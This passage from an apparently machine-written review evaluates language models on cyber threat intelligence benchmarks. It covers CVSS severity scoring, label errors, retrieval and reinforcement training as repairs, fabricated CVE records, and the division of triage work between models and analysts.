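| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.38 → 1.34 | 83.1 → 58.9 | 5.0 → 3.4 | 32 → 20 | 14 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.59 → 1.49 | 74.4 → 71.6 | 3.5 → 10.9 | 44 → 38 | 0 → 18 |

None of the percentages for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 changed by more than five points, but Gemma's did. Gemma's original average error of 1.38 points on CTIBench was calculated from at most seven readable vectors out of 1,000.

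The results also update the older findings. Sonnet 4.6's average severity error was 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 for Gemini 1.5, the best model on CTIBench in 2024. Mitigation improved much more, from 32.6 per cent for GPT-5 in 2025 to 59.6 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Attribution on AthenaBench has not clearly improved, since GPT-5 named the right group for 39 of 100 reports and Sonnet 4.6 for 42.

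Attribution scores depend heavily on the rule for giving credit. Llama 3.3 once named Transparent Tribe when the label was SideCopy, a related group, an answer that only CTIBench's lenient rule accepts. Across the 50 reports, Llama scored 44 per cent under the strict rule and 70 per cent under the lenient one. Qwen3.6 scored 30 points higher under the lenient rule.

Different rules, however, explain only a small part of why models score so much lower on AthenaBench than on CTIBench. Sonnet 4.6 scored 94 per cent on CTIBench under the lenient rule and 47 per cent on AthenaBench, and the common procedure narrowed that gap only to 40 points. Most of the gap must come from the reports themselves, which AthenaBench condenses into lists of facts.

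A common procedure can still be unfair. In CTIBench's attack technique task, the audit gives credit only for a completely correct list of techniques. GPT-5.4 scored 5.0 per cent under this rule, or three items out of 60, although GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score above 0.6 in 2024. The scores differ because F1 gives partial credit for an incomplete list and the audit's rule gives none, not because the newer model forgot the techniques.

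### Wrong reference labels

To look for wrong labels, Berriche and colleagues flagged each question on which at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the label. This produced 1,140 flags, 795 of them in AthenaBench and 37 in CTIBench. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions against sources such as the NVD and MITRE's catalogues.

| Result of the check | Questions | Share (%) |
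|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong and the models were right | 238 | 23.8 |
| The label was right | 653 | 65.4 |
| Both were wrong | 16 | 1.6 |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1 |

Two people reviewed 50 of these decisions and confirmed 46.

The researchers checked only questions on which models had already disagreed with the label, so the 23.8 per cent is not an error rate for the benchmarks. The number of flags is not an upper limit on wrong labels either, because the method misses a wrong label if most models give the same wrong answer or if they split between several other answers. Such a split could easily happen with a faulty question, such as the one that treats Magic Hound as a tool.

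Two of the confirmed errors are in severity labels, one too high and one too low. CTIBench labels all three impacts of CVE-2021-42141 High, for a score of 9.8, although the description mentions only denial of service. Most models rated only Availability High, for a score of 7.5, and the benchmark counted this as an underestimate of 2.3 points. AthenaBench labels CVE-2025-3484 as a local attack that needs a user's help, for a score of 7.8, although according to the description a remote attacker can run code without logging in. Most models correctly answered 9.8, and the benchmark counted this as an overestimate of two points.

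### Disagreement between human assessors

Many severity labels are disputed rather than plainly wrong. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four of eight common types of vulnerability.

Participants disagreed most about Scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers compared Scope ratings, roughly 60 per cent of participants chose Unchanged and 40 per cent chose Changed. The split was the same whether the correct answer was Changed, as for two website flaws, or Unchanged, as for flaws in Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to ten coin tosses. Models that get Scope wrong are therefore failing on a metric that many practitioners also find confusing.

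Participants had trouble even with a rating as simple as User Interaction. In a stored cross-site scripting attack, malicious code is stored on a web page and runs when somebody visits. FIRST's examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58 per cent of participants did. About 30 per cent of all participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the documentation while scoring did better.

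Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their earlier vulnerabilities again, and 68 per cent of them changed at least one severity level. Of the 118 repeated assessments, 67 kept the same level, 24 moved down and 27 moved up. The nearly even split between increases and decreases is consistent with random noise.

Like these volunteers, the organisations that supply most reference labels disagree with one another, even though they score vulnerabilities routinely. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's scores with those of the vendors, researchers and others who register CVEs. Of 43,997 vulnerabilities with ratings from both, 26,931 (61 per cent) had conflicting scores.

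CVE-2019-5736 is a flaw in runC, a program that runs other software in isolated containers. Four organisations published vectors for it, which give scores of 7.5 (SUSE), 7.7 (Red Hat) and 8.6 (Canonical and the NVD). Two analysts who had carried out the attack said it required administrator rights inside the container, but none of the four organisations had rated the required privileges High. The analysts' vector gives 7.7.

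Sometimes no model could match all the labels. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft vulnerabilities in which the description, weakness type and product were identical. Microsoft assigned different vectors within 75 of these groups, and the NVD did within 62. A model that sees only this information cannot tell which vector belongs to which vulnerability.

The choice of labels also affects a model's measured accuracy. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt CVSS-BERT, an older language model that predicts the eight ratings, and tested it on labels from different organisations. Its accuracy for User Interaction was about 40 per cent lower than the published result on labels from the security company Wordfence.

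### Do the labels lean in one direction?

The measured error is the model's own error minus the label's error, so labels that are consistently too high or too low shift the average signed error. If labels are too high as often and by as much as they are too low, their errors cancel out in that average, but not in the average distance between the model's scores and the labels.

Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the labels' errors have one of 0.6, and both are independent and follow a bell curve around zero:

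- With perfect labels, average distance = 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.80
- With noisy labels, average distance = 0.80 × √(1.0² + 0.6²) = 0.93
- Average signed error = 0 in both cases

If the labels were instead 0.3 points too low on average, the model would appear to inflate severity by 0.3 points without doing so.

Random errors in the labels can still distort results when researchers look only at flaws labelled Low. Assessors scored some of those flaws too low by mistake, so even a perfect model would seem to overrate them. The same effect would make the model seem to underrate flaws labelled Critical.

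The NVD's severity labels are probably biased upwards. NVD policy is to assume the worst case when details are missing. Its analysts also do not assign vectors with no impact, so its own ratings never include a score of zero.

Zhang and colleagues seem at first to point the other way. They report that when vendors disagree with the NVD, their scores tend to be about 1.2 points higher, while researchers' scores are about 1.1 points lower. But these figures come from a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences at once, and they compare each type of organisation with the other types rather than with the NVD. To compare vendors with the NVD, one has to add the regression's constant, −1.48. For a vendor's description of 50 words, the result is:

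- Vendor's score − NVD's score = −1.48 + 1.19 + 0.002 × 50 = −0.19

On this estimate, vendors score vulnerabilities slightly lower than the NVD does, and researchers score them much lower. The regression explains only about 12 per cent of the variation, so it gives an average tendency and cannot predict individual scores. If the NVD does tend to score too high, tests that use its labels understate the models' severity inflation.

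Since April 2026, NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that registered a vulnerability has supplied one. The National Vulnerability Database will rely on the supplied score instead, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). If supplied scores are lower on average than NIST's, the same model could appear to inflate severity more in a test built from 2026 records.

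The change also makes agreement harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues report much less conflict after January 2025, but they count a vulnerability as agreed when only the registering organisation has scored it. Part of the drop in conflict may therefore come from the NVD adding fewer scores of its own.

### Which error patterns could the tests have created?

Severity inflation probably does not come from the tests. Models overrated flaws relative to labels from the NVD, from Huntr and from the security firms that checked Claude's findings. The tests used different prompts and would not all have had the same faults. Individual labels can still be badly wrong. For three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues used to try out their structured format, two published labels disagreed, and in one case they were 8.1 and 3.5. The exact amount of inflation is therefore uncertain, especially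 in small samples.

| Error pattern | What faults in the tests could do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity inflation | Change its size, but probably not create it | It appears with several independent sources of labels |
| Average severity error of about one point | Create part of it | Random label errors add to the average distance |
| Worse results on newer threats | Create it or hide it | The measured differences are small, and the labels for old and new threats may differ in quality |
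| Weak answers on mitigation | Create nearly all of it for some models, but little for the strongest | Gemma 4 rose from 0.0 to 21.5 per cent, while Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 60 |
| Missed facts about tools and groups | Enlarge it | Some answer keys are wrong, but models also missed such facts when they wrote profiles of groups |
| Wrong attribution | Blur its size | The rule for related groups alone can move a score by 30 points |

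Answer keys can also go out of date. AthenaBench's mitigation labels reflect ATT&CK as of mid-2025, and MITRE has since published new versions. If MITRE has changed the mitigations for a technique, a model that has learned the current list will score lower than one that remembers the old list, and the test will wrongly record its knowledge as outdated.

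## Which repairs reduce these errors?

Letting models look things up has greatly improved their measured scores, but only where they lacked a fact. Web search raised GPT-5's mitigation score on AthenaBench from 32.6 to 51.9 per cent. Training with automatically checked answers has also greatly improved some small models. Severity inflation is harder to repair because it comes largely from how a model interprets evidence it already has.

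| Cause of the error | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact or remembers an old version | Web search or retrieval from a database | False or missing sources |
| The model seldom produces the right catalogue number | Training with checked rewards | Later changes to the catalogue |
| The model miscalculates a score | Computing the score in code | Wrong ratings in the vector |
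| Scores are too high on average | Subtracting the average error | Flaws in the wrong order |
| A bug report mixes evidence with speculation | A structured report format | Facts that nobody has established |
| Some answers are less reliable than others | Passing low-confidence answers to a person | Confident mistakes |

### Web search on AthenaBench

Alam and colleagues gave GPT-5 web search for three of AthenaBench's six tasks.

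| Task | Items | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation, F1 | 500 | 32.6 | 51.9 |
| Attribution, accuracy | 100 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| Attack technique, accuracy | 500 | 76.0 | 79.6 |

They left out severity and weakness type because those questions use public descriptions from the NVD, and a search could find the published answer. The 3.6-point gain on attack techniques may be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples.

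The TinyPilot scenario shows how search helped with mitigation. Without search, GPT-5 recommended network segmentation against the intruder's remote-control device. With search, it gave the expected answer, M1034 (Limit Hardware Installation), and cited ATT&CK's page for technique T1219.003. The question was very probably written from that page, which also lists the expected mitigation, so a model that finds the page can read the answer there.

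The researchers reworded ATT&CK's descriptions to make them harder to find. But a model that recognises the technique, as GPT-5 usually did without search, can look it up by name. Search improved recognition only a little but raised the mitigation score a lot, so most of that gain probably comes from looking up the technique rather than from better judgement. No experiment has separated the two, but one could do so by blocking ATT&CK's pages and their copies, then having experts rate the advice.

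Lookup is still useful when a security team needs ATT&CK's current list, which a human analyst would also look up. But the result does not show whether search helps a model choose the defence that would stop a particular intruder.

The score of 51.9 per cent may also understate how often GPT-5 found the right page. The prompt asks for exactly four mitigations, but ATT&CK lists only one for the TinyPilot technique. A model that listed that one and three others, as instructed, would have a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 40 per cent.

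The attribution gain is harder to carry over to real investigations. AthenaBench's questions come from published reports that name the attackers. The summary in the sample case about APT41 keeps some of the attackers' web addresses, and searching for one could lead to the original report. During a new attack, no such report exists yet. Search could still connect the attackers' malware or servers with earlier campaigns, but the gain would probably be smaller than 24 points.

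### Retrieval from security databases

A system can also search the security databases directly. Cheng, Liu and colleagues, in *CTIConnect*, tested ten models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5, on 691 questions under three conditions:

- **Closed book:** the model answers from memory.
- **Plain retrieval:** software fetches the database entries and report passages whose meaning seems closest to the question.
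- **Adapted retrieval:** the system prepares the search to suit the task. It may rewrite a description in the database's vocabulary, split a threat report into separate actions and search for each, or use a list of aliases to find reports that call the same group by different names.

The table gives average F1 scores for the ten models on five of the nine tasks. GPT-4 graded the group profiles.

| Task | Closed book | Plain retrieval | Adapted retrieval |
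|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness type of a vulnerability | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ATT&CK technique for a catalogued attack pattern | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| ATT&CK techniques in a threat report | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Weakness types in a threat report | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Profile of an attacker group | Not tested | 0.52 | 0.64 |

On the first row's test, GPT-5 scored only 0.15 from memory, yet in the AthenaBench study it named the right weakness type for 71.6 per cent of vulnerabilities without search. The wording of the questions or the scoring probably explains much of that difference, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.97 likely exaggerates how much retrieval helps.

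Plain retrieval lowered the score for finding techniques in threat reports for five of the ten models. GPT-5 scored 0.83 from memory, 0.74 with plain retrieval and 0.90 with adapted retrieval. According to Cheng and colleagues, models copied wrongly retrieved techniques into their answers. Searching for each action separately raised precision from 34.2 to 71.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored lower with adapted retrieval (0.57) than from memory (0.63).

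The researchers conclude that general improvements to search close only a small part of the gap between plain and adapted retrieval. Their GPT-4o results support this for questions that match one database entry to another, where F1 was 0.677 with plain retrieval, 0.732 with repeated searching and 0.977 with adapted retrieval. For threat reports, the scores were 0.610, 0.635 and 0.655, so repeated searching closed more than half of a much smaller gap.

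A model may also fail to use the right evidence after retrieval finds it. In 100 selected cases, the strongest models scored 89 per cent when retrieval had returned the correct evidence, and the weakest scored 61 per cent.

Text search works poorly when the answer lies in the relationships between entries, such as which groups use a program that carries out a certain technique. *MITRE-SAGE* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) therefore stores data from MITRE and the NVD as a graph, with entries as points and their relationships as links. A model with 14 billion parameters receives the question and selects which of three smaller models to use. One writes queries for the graph, another searches text and the third searches the web. Other models then remove irrelevant material before the 14-billion-parameter model writes the answer.

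The researchers also built a test of 3,000 questions in eight tasks, and the table covers the four that are multiple-choice. The text retrieval system in the third column used Qwen2.5 32B, which is larger than any model in MITRE-SAGE.

| Task | GPT-4.1 from memory (%) | Text retrieval (%) | MITRE-SAGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following links between entries | 31.0 | 22.8 | 89.0 |
| Identifying an entry from its links | 38.4 | 32.4 | 72.4 |
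| Identifying an entry from a description | 62.0 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| Matching a detection rule to a technique | 86.0 | 54.0 | 65.2 |

MITRE-SAGE had the best results on five of the eight tasks, including profiles of groups and malware. Text retrieval did better at identifying entries from descriptions, and GPT-4.1 did better on detection rules and general security concepts, the only two tasks whose questions came from outside the databases in the graph. The system is therefore strong at finding facts stored in its graph, which is useful but narrower than answering security questions in general.

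Habibzadeh and colleagues did not give GPT-4.1 access to the graph, so their comparison cannot show whether a team of small models is better than one strong model with the same data.

### Training with automatically checked rewards

Another option is to train a model to recall the catalogues better. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a program can check many security answers, such as a mitigation number or a weakness type, without a human grader.

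They started from an existing method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to each training question, and a program gives each answer a reward r between 0 and 1. The method then compares each reward with the other seven:

- Advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of eight answers is right. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with obscure catalogue numbers. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering correctly, all eight answers will be wrong 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸).

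The researchers added MinervaRL to handle these hard questions. When none of the eight answers is fully right, the system supplies the correct answer and prompts for a short explanation of it. Filters discard poor explanations, and the model then trains on the original question and an accepted explanation. The model gets no such hints during testing.

Alam, Piplai and colleagues used MinervaRL to train four small open models on 32,000 examples. Across 12 tests, the average score was 15.8 percentage points higher than before training and 4.3 points higher than with GRPO alone. Results on AthenaBench's mitigation and severity tasks varied widely. Each cell in the table gives the scores before training, with GRPO alone and with MinervaRL, in that order.

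| Model | Mitigation, F1 (%) | Severity score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 → 30.9 → 42.1 | 76.0 → 82.6 → 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.4 → 15.4 → 29.3 | 2.8 → 56.5 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.5 → 8.2 → 20.1 | 69.0 → 68.8 → 79.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.5 → 3.8 → 5.1 | 76.5 → 88.1 → 80.0 |

After training, Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-5's closed-book mitigation score but stayed well below the roughly 60 per cent that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached in 2026. Qwen3 4B got slightly worse at mitigation, so the method does not work for every model.

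Some of the improvement comes from better-formatted answers. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.8 per cent on severity, far below what a program would get by always answering 6.15, which suggests that most of the model's vectors were unreadable.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the severity scores imply that the average error fell from 1.85 to 0.95 points, but they do not show whether the remaining errors are overestimates. The training reward for severity depends on how close the predicted score is to the reference score, so a model could earn a high reward for a wrong vector that happens to give nearly the right score.

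The researchers chose which version of each trained model to keep partly by its score on a small edition of AthenaBench. That edition includes 100 of the 500 mitigation questions in the final test, which may have inflated the final scores. They chose the GRPO models in the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the absolute scores. They trained each model only once, and another run might have given different results.

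The models improved most on the types of task they were trained on. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 37.1 to 61.7 per cent on those tasks, and from 54.4 to 59.5 per cent on the rest. This kind of training stores the catalogue in the model's weights, so the model's knowledge will go out of date when MITRE revises the links, whereas a retrieval system needs only a new copy of the database.

### Computing the score and correcting the average

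The simplest repair for severity errors, which Feng and colleagues recommend, is to have the model produce only the CVSS vector and let software apply the formula. This removes arithmetic mistakes but doesn't correct wrong ratings in the vector.

Software can also show how much a missing fact could change a severity score. If a report on the Snipe-IT flaw didn't specify whether the loss of confidentiality was Low or High, a tool could calculate both scores, 5.4 and 7.1, and prompt the user for the missing fact. Feng and colleagues suggest reporting such alternatives under a written policy. They also suggest having a person check High and Critical ratings that depend on a chain of possible events, a change of Scope or missing information.

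If a model's scores are too high on average, a team could measure the average error on flaws with trusted scores and subtract it from every new score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested four correction methods outside security, on a language model that rated the quality of texts at 3.02 on average when the reference ratings averaged 3.78. With as few as 100 rated examples, all four methods brought the average to within 0.08 of the reference. This doesn't show that the individual ratings were accurate, because a program that rated every text 3.78 would also match the average.

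For security teams, the order of the scores often matters more than their average. In an invented example, a model overrates one flaw by 2.7 points and scores two others correctly, so its average signed error is (2.7 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.9.

| Flaw | Reference score | Model's score | Model's score minus 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| B | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| C | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8.9 |

After the correction, the average signed error is zero, but flaw A still ranks above flaw B, because subtracting the same number from both scores cannot change their order. The correction also lowers B from High to Medium and C from Critical to High, and it raises the average distance from the reference scores from 0.9 to 1.2 points. The vector for flaw A still gives 8.1, so its corrected score no longer matches its ratings.

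Models tend to overrate minor flaws most, but the team can't apply a larger correction to those flaws without knowing which ones are minor, and the model often misjudges that. To fix the ranking by severity, a correction has to use information about each flaw. The structured report format tried by Feng and colleagues does this, though they tried it on only four reports. Fine-tuning on bug reports still left at least 44 per cent of severity levels wrong.

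### Confidence and declining to answer

Software can reduce errors by accepting only the answers in which a model is most confident and passing the other questions to a person. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and 54 of its 60 most confident answers are right. If the software accepts only those 60, accuracy on the accepted answers is 90 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for all 100. But a person then has to deal with the other 40 questions, including 16 that the model had answered correctly.

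*When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes such a system for vulnerabilities in vehicles. It estimates the probability that a vulnerability matches an entry in a catalogue of attacks. The system confirms a match automatically if the probability is high enough, sends less certain matches to an analyst and holds the rest until there is more evidence. Users can change how many matches are handled each way by moving the thresholds, without retraining the system.

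This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In tests of how well models extract facts from threat reports, Qian compared several possible signals:

- **Stated confidence:** a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives with its answer.
- **Repetition:** the share of five runs, with some randomness in the settings, that produce the same answer.
- **Mentions:** how often the name appears in the report.

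Qian decided before the test that a signal would meet the standard only if precision among the 30 per cent of answers it ranked highest was at least 10 percentage points above overall precision. The table shows the actual differences in points, first for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then for GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Fact to extract | Stated confidence | Repetition | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | +4.2 / +31.9 | +17.9 / +22.5 | +36.7 / +34.0 |
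| Vulnerabilities | +6.3 / +10.9 | +11.8 / +13.1 | +8.4 / +8.2 |
| Attack methods | +6.6 / +7.6 | +15.3 / +15.7 | −3.4 / −6.3 |

Only repetition met the standard in all six cases. On a larger set of reports, it met the standard in four cases and fell short on vulnerabilities for both models. Counting mentions worked best for groups, probably because a report mentions its main subject many times. Counting failed for attack methods because models answer with standard names, while reports often describe the methods in other words.

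Repetition can help analysts decide which answers to review first, but it does not make those answers reliable enough to accept unchecked. For vulnerabilities, 17 to 19 per cent of the answers Qian suggests reviewing first counted as correct, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of all answers. Many of the rest were background mentions.

In the experiment with false sentences, the false answers that the models accepted reappeared on average in about 89 per cent of the repeated runs, and the models stated as much confidence in them as in true ones. Each model was given the same false sentence in all five runs, so agreement between the runs shows that the model interprets the text consistently, not that the text is true. A sentence withdrawing the true vulnerability also made DeepSeek drop it from 34.1 per cent of its answers and GLM from 76.2 per cent.

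Thresholds also need regular adjustment. On a newer collection of reports from 2022 to 2025, the signals still ranked better answers higher, but the fixed thresholds from the older collection no longer suited all types of fact.

### When the retrieved source is false

Retrieval passes on any errors in the source. In late July 2026, somebody used a new GitHub repository to publish dozens of security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. The reported flaws had CVE numbers, and the NVD listed some as Critical. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), from the security company JFrog, reports that 54 of the 55 advisories were fabricated and that the other contained a real bug with unverified details.

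JFrog's researchers examined six of the SQLite records. They compared each with the program's source code and ran the supplied attack code on official versions, using a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. The record for CVE-2026-51302, which had a score of 9.8, placed the flaw in a function that did not exist in the affected version. Another record cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines.

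The press article *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes the six as critical, but JFrog's table lists three as Critical and three as High. The "perfect 10" in the headline was Red Hat's initial score for CVE-2026-51302, which the software company soon lowered to 7.6. It is also less certain that AI invented the flaws than that they are false, because Berger relies partly on GPTZero, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and such tools make mistakes.

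The false records got through because few organisations check a flaw before giving it a CVE number. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE and most other organisations that assign numbers for other people's software trust the requester. These organisations often lack the money or equipment to reproduce the flaw. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, a day after JFrog's article.

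Until then, a model that looked up CVE-2026-51302 would have found an official record with a score of 9.8. Checking a second database might not have exposed the error, because databases copy from one another. Berger warns that an AI agent could write a patch for code that does not exist, though the article reports no case of this.

Checking the record against the software would have caught the mistake. For some details this is simple, since a program can test whether a named function exists in the stated version or whether a file is long enough to contain the cited line. Models may also be able to help. According to a post on the SQLite User Forum (2026), the software company SUSE ran many of the records through Claude, which classified them as fabricated.

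## What should an organisation let a model decide?

An organisation can give a model more freedom where a mistake does little harm, the answer is easy to check and the result is reversible. The error rate alone isn't enough to decide this. A model that is wrong one time in ten may be good enough to draft a summary that an analyst will edit, but far too unreliable to disconnect servers on its own.

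| Task | What a wrong answer costs | Cheap to check? | Possible to undo? | Suggested division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | False or missing details | Usually, if each statement links to its source | Yes, until publication | The model drafts, and an analyst checks and publishes |
| Ranking findings | An urgent flaw waits | Only by sampling the bottom of the list | Yes, except for the lost time | The model ranks, and people start at the top and sample the rest |
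| Closing a report | A real flaw stays open and nobody is looking at it | Rarely, except for facts that a program can test | Only if somebody notices | The model suggests, and a person decides |
| Recommending a defence | Wasted work and false reassurance | Partly, by testing | Yes, until somebody acts on it | The model lists options, and an expert chooses |
| Applying a defence | Outages, lost data or a flaw that remains open | Partly, by testing | Sometimes | Software makes tested, reversible changes, and a person approves the rest |

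An organisation can use the same score to rank reports and to close them, but closing is riskier because nobody may ever look at a closed report again. A low-ranked report is still on the list when new evidence arrives.

### A queue of 1,000 findings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has 1,000 findings, of which 200 are urgent. A model flags 90 per cent of the urgent ones and 40 per cent of the rest:

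- Urgent findings flagged = 0.90 × 200 = 180
- Other findings flagged = 0.40 × 800 = 320
- Queue = 180 + 320 = 500, of which 180 / 500 = 36 per cent are urgent
- Urgent findings missed = 200 − 180 = 20

The model has halved the number of findings the team has to read, but nearly two-thirds of the queue is not urgent, and 20 urgent findings are outside it. If the team closes the other 500 findings unread, it will close those 20 too. A random sample of 50 of those 500 would include two of the urgent ones on average, and none about 12 per cent of the time.

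The team can change this balance by moving the threshold, the score above which the model flags a finding. The rows below are all hypothetical, and the middle one is the original example.

| Threshold | Urgent findings flagged | Other findings flagged | Queue | Urgent share of queue | Urgent findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Middle | 90% | 40% | 500 | 36% | 20 |
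| Lenient | 98% | 75% | 796 | 25% | 4 |
| None (review everything) | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 20% | 0 |

The best choice depends on how much a missed urgent finding costs compared with one review. If a review costs 1 unit and a missed urgent finding costs m units, mostly through delay, the total costs are:

- Strict = 200 + 80m
- Middle = 500 + 20m
- Lenient = 796 + 4m
- Review everything = 1,000

Of these four options, the strict threshold is best if m is below 5, the middle one if m is between 5 and 18.5, the lenient one if m is between 18.5 and 51, and reviewing everything if m is above 51.

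In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. At that price, reviewing everything in the hypothetical queue would save money if a missed urgent finding cost more than about $1,800 on average. A serious break-in can cost far more, but many urgent flaws never lead to one, so the average is hard to estimate.

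The limit is often staff time rather than money. Suppose the team has time for only 300 reviews. If it picks them at random from the middle threshold's queue of 500, it will reach about 108 urgent findings. If it starts with the 200 findings that also pass the strict threshold and then picks 100 at random from the remaining 300, it will reach about 140. The team cannot order its queue this way if the model gives most findings the same high rating.

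A model that overrates severity on average can still underrate individual flaws, so its errors are not always on the safe side. If it overrates nine flaws by one point each and underrates a tenth by four points, its average signed error is (9 × 1 − 4) / 10 = +0.5. The tenth flaw might be a 9.0 that the model scores 5.0, which would drop it out of the queue. The nine overrated flaws also compete with urgent ones for reviewers' time.

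### Triage, search and drafting in a working team

*CyberThreat-Eval*, published in March 2026 by researchers mainly at Microsoft, gives a real example of such a queue. It uses records from a company's threat analysts, who decide which articles deserve attention, search for further evidence and then draft a report. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all well behind today's best.

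For the first stage, analysts had judged 488 articles. The published percentages fit a total of 99 relevant ones, which gives these counts when the models read a short description of each incident:

| Model | Articles accepted | Relevant articles among them | Relevant articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 273 | 98 (36%) | 1 |
| o3-mini | 226 | 90 (40%) | 9 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 286 | 97 (34%) | 2 |
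| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 279 | 97 (35%) | 2 |

All four models accepted more than twice as many articles as the analysts had, and each still missed some relevant ones. Even so, GPT-4o would make a useful first filter. It rejected 215 articles (44 per cent of the total), and only one of those was relevant. When given the full articles instead, it accepted that one too, but it accepted 326 articles in all, so the main effect was to give the analysts more to read.

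The models then gave relevant articles a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They matched the analysts' score in only 55 to 60 per cent of cases, and the average signed difference was between +0.45 and +0.68. If this is the model's score minus the analyst's, as is usual, the models rated these threats as less urgent on average than the analysts did. Models that let too much through at one stage can therefore underrate urgency at the next.

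The priority scheme can also pass on errors in CVSS scores. An attack on a single company gets priority 1 if it exploits a vulnerability scored 9 or higher, and usually priority 2 if the score is lower. An inflated score could therefore raise such an attack from priority 2 to priority 1, even if the model assessed everything else about it correctly.

In the search stage, the models looked for web pages that added new information to a first article. GPT-4o examined an average of 6.2 pages per incident and found 3.5 that did, while its fine-tuned version found only 0.4. Another language model judged whether the information was new, but the test did not measure whether it was true. An analyst can open a handful of pages quickly, so search is a fairly safe task to give a model, as long as nobody assumes the list is complete.

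Results in the drafting stage depended on the kind of detail:

- **Indicators of compromise** are traces of an attack, such as the digital fingerprints of malicious files. GPT-4o and o3-mini were right about 82 to 85 per cent of those they listed. One model mistook the identifier of a software change for the fingerprint of a malicious file.
- **ATT&CK techniques** were much harder. Only 28 to 35 per cent of the techniques the same two models listed were right, and they found only 18 to 23 per cent of the expected ones.
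- **Explanations of how an attack happened** were better than profiles of the attackers. GPT-4o's explanations scored 3.7 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 1.5 for its profiles. GPT-4o also did the grading, using criteria that experts had helped write.

The company uses a system called the Threat Research Agent for this work. A model searches and drafts, software checks technical details against outside databases such as VirusTotal, and analysts correct the result. Their corrections also shape later prompts.

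The measured gains are smaller than the study's text suggests. The text reports a rise of 26 percentage points in precision for indicators of compromise, but the published scores rose by only 1.9 to 5.3 points. GPT-4o's score rose by 2.6 points, so the figure in the text may be missing a decimal point. With o3-mini, precision for ATT&CK techniques rose from 35 to 42 per cent, but recall fell from 18 to 16 per cent. Attacker profiles improved more clearly, with GPT-4o's relevance score rising from 1.5 to 2.9.

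The experiment did not compare analysts who used the system with analysts who worked alone, so it cannot show how much time the system saves or how many errors the analysts catch. One reviewer praised the system for finding that attackers had exploited a built-in administrator account with a blank password on many MikroTik network devices, a detail the reviewer had overlooked in several articles. The researchers conclude that the system still needs human oversight.

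### Closing reports at the curl project

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented how AI changed the security reports that the project receives. Stenberg gives the first two confirmed rates below in posts about curl's bug bounty, and Stenberg gives the third in a post from April 2026.

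| Period | What changed | Reports confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Starting point, 477 reports | 15.4% |
| 2025 | By July, about a fifth of reports were "AI slop", low-quality text from a model | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | Almost every report involved AI, but most were of high quality | 15–16% |

The early AI reports often contained made-up details. In one that Stenberg analyses in the October slides, the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging tool's output was fabricated. Such reports still took time to handle. In mid-2025, each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work.

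curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The confirmed rate recovered soon afterwards, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so the figures cannot show how much of the recovery came from removing the money.
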